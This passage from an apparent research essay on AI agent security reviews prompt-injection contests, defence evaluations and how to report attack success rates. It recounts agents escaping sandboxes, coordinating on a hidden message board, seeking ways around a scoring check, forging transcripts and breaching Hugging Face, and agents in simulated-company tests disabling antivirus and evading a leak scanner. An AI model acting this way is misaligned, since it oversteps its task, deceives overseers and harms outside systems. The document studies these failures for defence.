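In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the prompt-based defence Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of 80 scenarios. This suggests that they slightly overstate their finding when they say that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. But the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary considerably between runs, and they believe that several parallel runs would succeed far more often.

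Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly. They add that models became more robust only when training found new attacks as it went, and then only to the types of attack used. This supports training against an automated attacker, as in self-play. But Data Sentinel still failed, even though its training allowed for an adaptive attacker.

None of the twelve defences limits what agents can do or uses voting among agents. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs because those designs' fixed plans guarantee that the attack fails in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks whose plan depends partly on what the agent reads. These results are not evidence about detectors like BlindGuard and SAIGuard, which watch a whole network of agents, although it would be surprising if they were immune.

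### Paying people to attack

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack was also run on, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of this gap comes from having many people try. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

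The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, it was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it, so MELON made attacks much harder but did not stop them all. Other comparisons from the contest are harder to interpret. For example, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people attempted the two challenges, or because participants had learned from one before trying the other.

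The security company Gray Swan ran a far larger competition with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes of $171,800. The 44 scenarios included getting a medical clerk's agent to reveal another patient's records. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and human experts heard appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model on every type of behaviour tested.

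Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This matters for the travel office, whose web reader mostly reads text written by strangers. Attacks that worked against the more resistant models also tended to work against the others, so an attacker can develop an injection on one model and use it on another.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition on hidden injections only, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The participants again broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew steadily with the number of attempts until the end, so the attackers do not seem to have been running out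 of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. They use the term because their attackers knew the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for, and real attackers usually know less. But the success rates also depend on the attackers' skill, and a few skilled participants were responsible for a large share of the successes. A more skilled team could have succeeded more often with the same knowledge.

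The overall success rate also depends on the denominator. The follow-up competition recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Participants could look at the agent's reply before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts, 12.8% of which succeeded. The 2025 competition had similar rates, about 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of user sessions. Comparing one competition's lower figure with the other's higher one would wrongly suggest a large change in security.

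Gray Swan now repeats the hidden-injection contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on complete agent products.

Automated attacks have also grown in scale. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses eight teams of two agents to attack each scenario. Each agent gets up to 20 tries, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The targets include Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The researchers switched off the filters around the Gemini models, so the test measures those models' own resistance, not that of Google's products.

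### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the travel office tries 25 injections on its web reader and none of them works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)^25. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

One attack in nine could still succeed. The office would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

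Even then, the limit would hold only for attacks of the same kind. If the standard injection against GPT-5 Mini ran on the same 80 scenarios as the search attack, its zero successes put the limit at 3.7%, yet the search succeeded in 75% of them. More runs of the standard injection would not have revealed this. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which puts the limit at about 0.3%, but that limit does not cover an attacker who rewrites the injection after each failure. The formula also does not fit MaMa's search, because the search's attempts are not independent.

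A second calculation shows why a low rate per attempt can be poor protection. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the follow-up competition, it is still 39%. A stranger can post a hundred reviews at almost no cost.

This calculation assumes that the 1% success rate applies to the scenario under attack. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average rate is also 1%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of any success.

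It is therefore better to measure the effect of repetition directly, so that a buyer doesn't have to assume that attempts are independent. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks from their competition and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and with ten attempts this rose to nearly all of them for most models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* uses a similar measure, the share of scenarios in which the first k adaptive attempts all fail.

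### What a credible test reports

A reader can judge a claimed success rate only if the test report includes at least the following:

- The attacker's powers. An attacker in AgentDojo can write part of an email, while one in PEAR may rewrite the planner's standing instructions. A rate of 70% would be alarming in the first case and much less surprising in the second.
- The attacker's knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing this and 95% of the time once the researchers had explained it.
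- The search budget. When the search attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, it needed a median of 58 attempts, so a search that stopped at 25 would have missed more than half of these successes. The attacker that learned to beat Data Sentinel failed almost completely at first and then improved suddenly. Researchers who had ended the test early would have reported a strong defence.
- Utility with the defence switched on, both with and without an attack. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.
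- The strongest attack as well as the average, and what counts as one attempt. A low average can hide a single ruinous success.
- The judge's errors. In a check of 100 runs from BAD-ACTS, fixed rules agreed with human judges 98% of the time and a language model agreed 80% of the time. The model often overlooked successful attacks that differed slightly from the stated goal. If all its errors were of this kind, it would have understated the success rate by 20 percentage points.

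Judges can also err in the attacker's favour. In the tests of StruQ, the learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Most teams could not check 270,000 attempts this way, but they can check a random sample and publish the judge's error rate.

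A report that meets these conditions lets another team repeat the test with a larger budget, but it cannot prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, since a defence's designers often know best where it is weak.

### A live arena with rewarded attackers

In all of these contests, people or programs attacked a system that stayed the same. In ARIA's planned Arena, the agents under attack will belong to competing teams, who can improve them between rounds. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) describes two kinds of test. Benchmarks score a single agent on one skill, and anyone can run them at home. Challenges bring several agents together, each with a task and a set of security rules, such as not revealing its user's data.

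Ordinary participants score points for finishing their tasks and keeping to their rules. Red teams aim only to make other agents break their rules. ARIA plans to plot utility against security. The tentative prizes are £250,000 a quarter, divided among the active challenges, and £1 million a season. The organisers also expect attacks on the Arena itself, such as one team entering under many names to distort the rankings.

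The March plan was to open the Arena in October 2026. ARIA now expects it to open in early 2027. It has published an initial specification, but there are no results yet. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It will be a physical site in the UK where agents run small businesses, make payments, operate machines and sell real products.

The Arena would fill a gap, since AgentDojo has only one agent, and the attacks in BAD-ACTS and PEAR do not change in response to new defences. But its scoring will determine which attacks people look for, and under the March plan a red team earns nothing for preventing another agent from finishing its task. Red teams may therefore miss attacks that only stall a group, as the Byzantine agents did in the experiments of Berdoz and colleagues. ARIA also does not promise to equalise the teams' computing budgets, so a high rank may partly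 reflect how much a team spent on computing. ARIA intends to release transcripts of the sessions at some point. Outsiders could then recheck the scores, and the next round's attackers could study how each defence had behaved.

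## What incidents and live tests show about trust assumptions

ARIA's Arena has not opened yet, but agents have already attacked real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had hijacked the agents or fed them hostile text, although most of the defences described so far assume that trouble starts in one of these ways.

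### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations.

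On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of these agents began sharing an improvised message board. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

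Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator control of one cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July.

The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than a solved one to come up there:

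(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

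The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

### The isolation that OpenAI assumed

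OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents all got software packages from one internal service, many with the same login. The service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another and leave notes. Agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, but they could leave notes using only the permissions they needed to install a package.

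OpenAI's map of the system showed no way for one agent to message another. But a store that every agent can read and write connects every pair of agents. Among 1,200 agents, that makes 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible links that no designer planned and no filter monitored. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee does not cover shared memory either, so a designer who relies on a tree of agents also has to check what the agents can write to.

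Many agents also treated data on the board as instructions, carrying out requests and assignments that strangers had left there. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels during training, where it sometimes earned rewards. A system like CaMeL would in principle stop a stranger's note from changing an agent's plan, but it would have been hard to apply to these tasks because nobody can write a full plan in advance for breaking into an unfamiliar program.

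### Alarms that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring was partly effective. Agents in training runs had been leaving one another notes since May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and investigating staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

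On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the known flaws, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave notes. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood how significant the messages were, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

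Studies of detectors such as BlindGuard measure how often the detectors flag the right agent, and assume that the flagged agent is then isolated. In June the alarm was correct and a human confirmed the cause, but the run continued, a decision that a better detector would not have changed.

OpenAI argues that its other defences would have helped. It says its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI also reports that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had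 acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses the failure in June more directly than any of the detectors.

### Agents that trusted one another

The agents on the board divided up the work. One of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents near the end of their computing budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The agents also had rules for shared equipment, such as "hold" and "veto", which worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, heard none and went ahead.

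Anyone could post on the agents' board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys, and they signed 429 messages, under 1% of those on the board. Since each agent announced its own key, a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had posted the key. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. In this case, the signatures helped agents that were attacking someone else.

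Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but cited its value to the group and a wish to help their peers. On the forum LessWrong, the page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

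The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour of this kind may be correlated across copies of a model, which would weaken fault tolerance. A majority vote among those 533 agents, for example, would have approved the attack. However, they had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how a fresh copy of the model would vote.

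### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover the message boards of May or the events after 13 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different model in that later episode used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

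The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, some of which they did not notice for a while, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they could not rule that out.

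The transcripts may not be fully reliable. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The forgeries they found were all small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, or if the two organisations count tampering differently.

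Monitoring and audits both rely on accurate records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their task, 25 of which also involved deception. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every catalogued case, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. The July transcripts suggest that designers should keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

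OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used free computing credits. A reader on LessWrong objects that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. The investigators' account is still the best outside evidence available, and it is less favourable to OpenAI on the tampering than the company's own account.

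### A simulated company

The July agents were working on hacking tasks, but the experiments in Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) gave agents ordinary office work. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, built a computer network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and ran three scenarios on it.

The first involved no attacker. A user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted report on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which got an "access denied" page and reported that it could not continue. The lead agent falsely said the board of directors was furious and ordered the analyst to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst found one, gave itself administrator access and returned the report.

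In the second scenario, someone asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file, which was malware. The server's antivirus program blocked the download. The agent probably stopped there in most runs, but in one it found an administrator's password in a file, switched off the antivirus program and completed the download.

In the third scenario, an author agent and a reviewer agent wrote social media posts together. A user demanded a post containing a system's login details and claimed that management had approved it. The reviewer usually refused. In some runs, though, the author persuaded it that such decisions were not theirs to make, and when a leak scanner blocked the post, the two agents looked for ways to disguise the password. A few of their attempts got past the scanner.

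Only the first scenario was free of adversarial prompting, although Irregular's online summary describes all the experiments that way. The other two began with a malicious request, though the attacker did not tell the agents to bypass the antivirus program or the scanner. Those two scenarios are better evidence about outsiders who exploit an agent's eagerness than about agents that act against their owners unprompted.

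The agents' standing instructions were also forceful. Irregular told the lead agent not to "take no for an answer" and to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles, and told the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular defends this by saying that developers often write such instructions because they help agents finish their work. This is plausible, but the report doesn't compare them with calmer instructions, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour they caused. A travel office could easily make the same mistake by telling its planner to secure a room whatever happens. If a hotel's system then refused the booking agent access, the planner's instructions would imply that it shouldn't accept the refusal.

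In Irregular's MegaCorp scenarios, the wiki's secret key was in its published source code, and the backup agent could read a file containing an administrator's password. Either mistake would also have helped a human intruder. These details don't support Irregular's claim that MegaCorp's conventional security failed because it was designed for a different threat, not because it was poorly implemented. Proper confinement would have removed both mistakes, so the experiments don't show that proper confinement fails against agents.

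### Which defences were there

The table separates defences that were in place from those that only seem likely to have helped.

| Case | Entry point | Failed assumption | View that addresses it | Was the defence present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes | A package service that the agents shared | Separate sandboxes keep agents apart and offline | Limiting what agents can do | Yes, with a gap; tighter limits are inferred to help |
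| OpenAI's plan for the tests | The same service | Agents under test will not join forces against their environment | Planning against the strongest attacker | Inferred to help; OpenAI is now building automated attacks on its own systems |
| OpenAI's alarms | Suspicious traffic inside the network | Staff who investigate an alarm will see what it means | Detecting attacks at run time | Yes; it raised alarms, but the tests continued or resumed |
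| The message board | Requests from other agents | Enough agents will stay within their task to restrain the rest | Tolerating compromised agents | No; unlikely to help among copies of one model |
| Hugging Face | Users' login credentials, visible online | Whoever presents a credential is its owner | Building trust between owners | Inferred to help, if credentials are tied to the owner's key |
| MegaCorp's wiki | An ordinary request | An agent that is denied access will stop | Limiting what agents can do | Yes, but the wiki had a flaw |
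| MegaCorp's backup server | A malicious request | An agent cannot switch off the controls on its own machine | Limiting what agents can do | Yes, until the agent found a password |
| MegaCorp's posts | A malicious request | A second agent's review is an independent check | Requiring separate approval, and detection | Yes; it stopped most runs |

In the last row, the reviewer and the author both received claims from the same user, and neither could check them. An approver with its own source of information, such as a record of what management had signed, would not have depended on the author's account. The fifth row shows the same weakness between organisations. The agents presented genuine credentials, so checking the credentials alone could not distinguish them from the owner.

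The entries marked "inferred" are based on reasoning about one incident. A defence that blocked the agents' route might only have led them to use another. This happened in July, when OpenAI closed one way of leaving notes and the agents found a second.

### How common this is

These cases can't show how often agents misbehave in general. Irregular says that its agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but publishes no figures and does not name the models. It also gives two examples from ordinary use, in which agents got around access controls or took login tokens, but does not report how often agents stopped when they should have. Its source for the first example is a Reddit post. In the OpenAI tests, 1,200 agents out of at least 20,000 would be 6% at most, but these agents had unusually large computing budgets, many had impossible tasks, and the usual safeguards were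 off. Existing safety benchmarks do not provide a general rate either, because, as *Agents of Chaos* argues, they are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

Even a very low rate of attacks by agents can matter when a company runs many of them, just as a low success rate does when an attacker makes many attempts. If one agent in 10,000 would attack the infrastructure it runs on, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does so is about 86%. Testing a few hundred agents one at a time would probably reveal nothing. A hundredfold reduction, about what OpenAI reports for its production instructions, would lower the chance to 2%, but with a million agents it would rise again to 63%. Assuming independence also understates the danger once agents can communicate, because the first to find a way out can tell the others.
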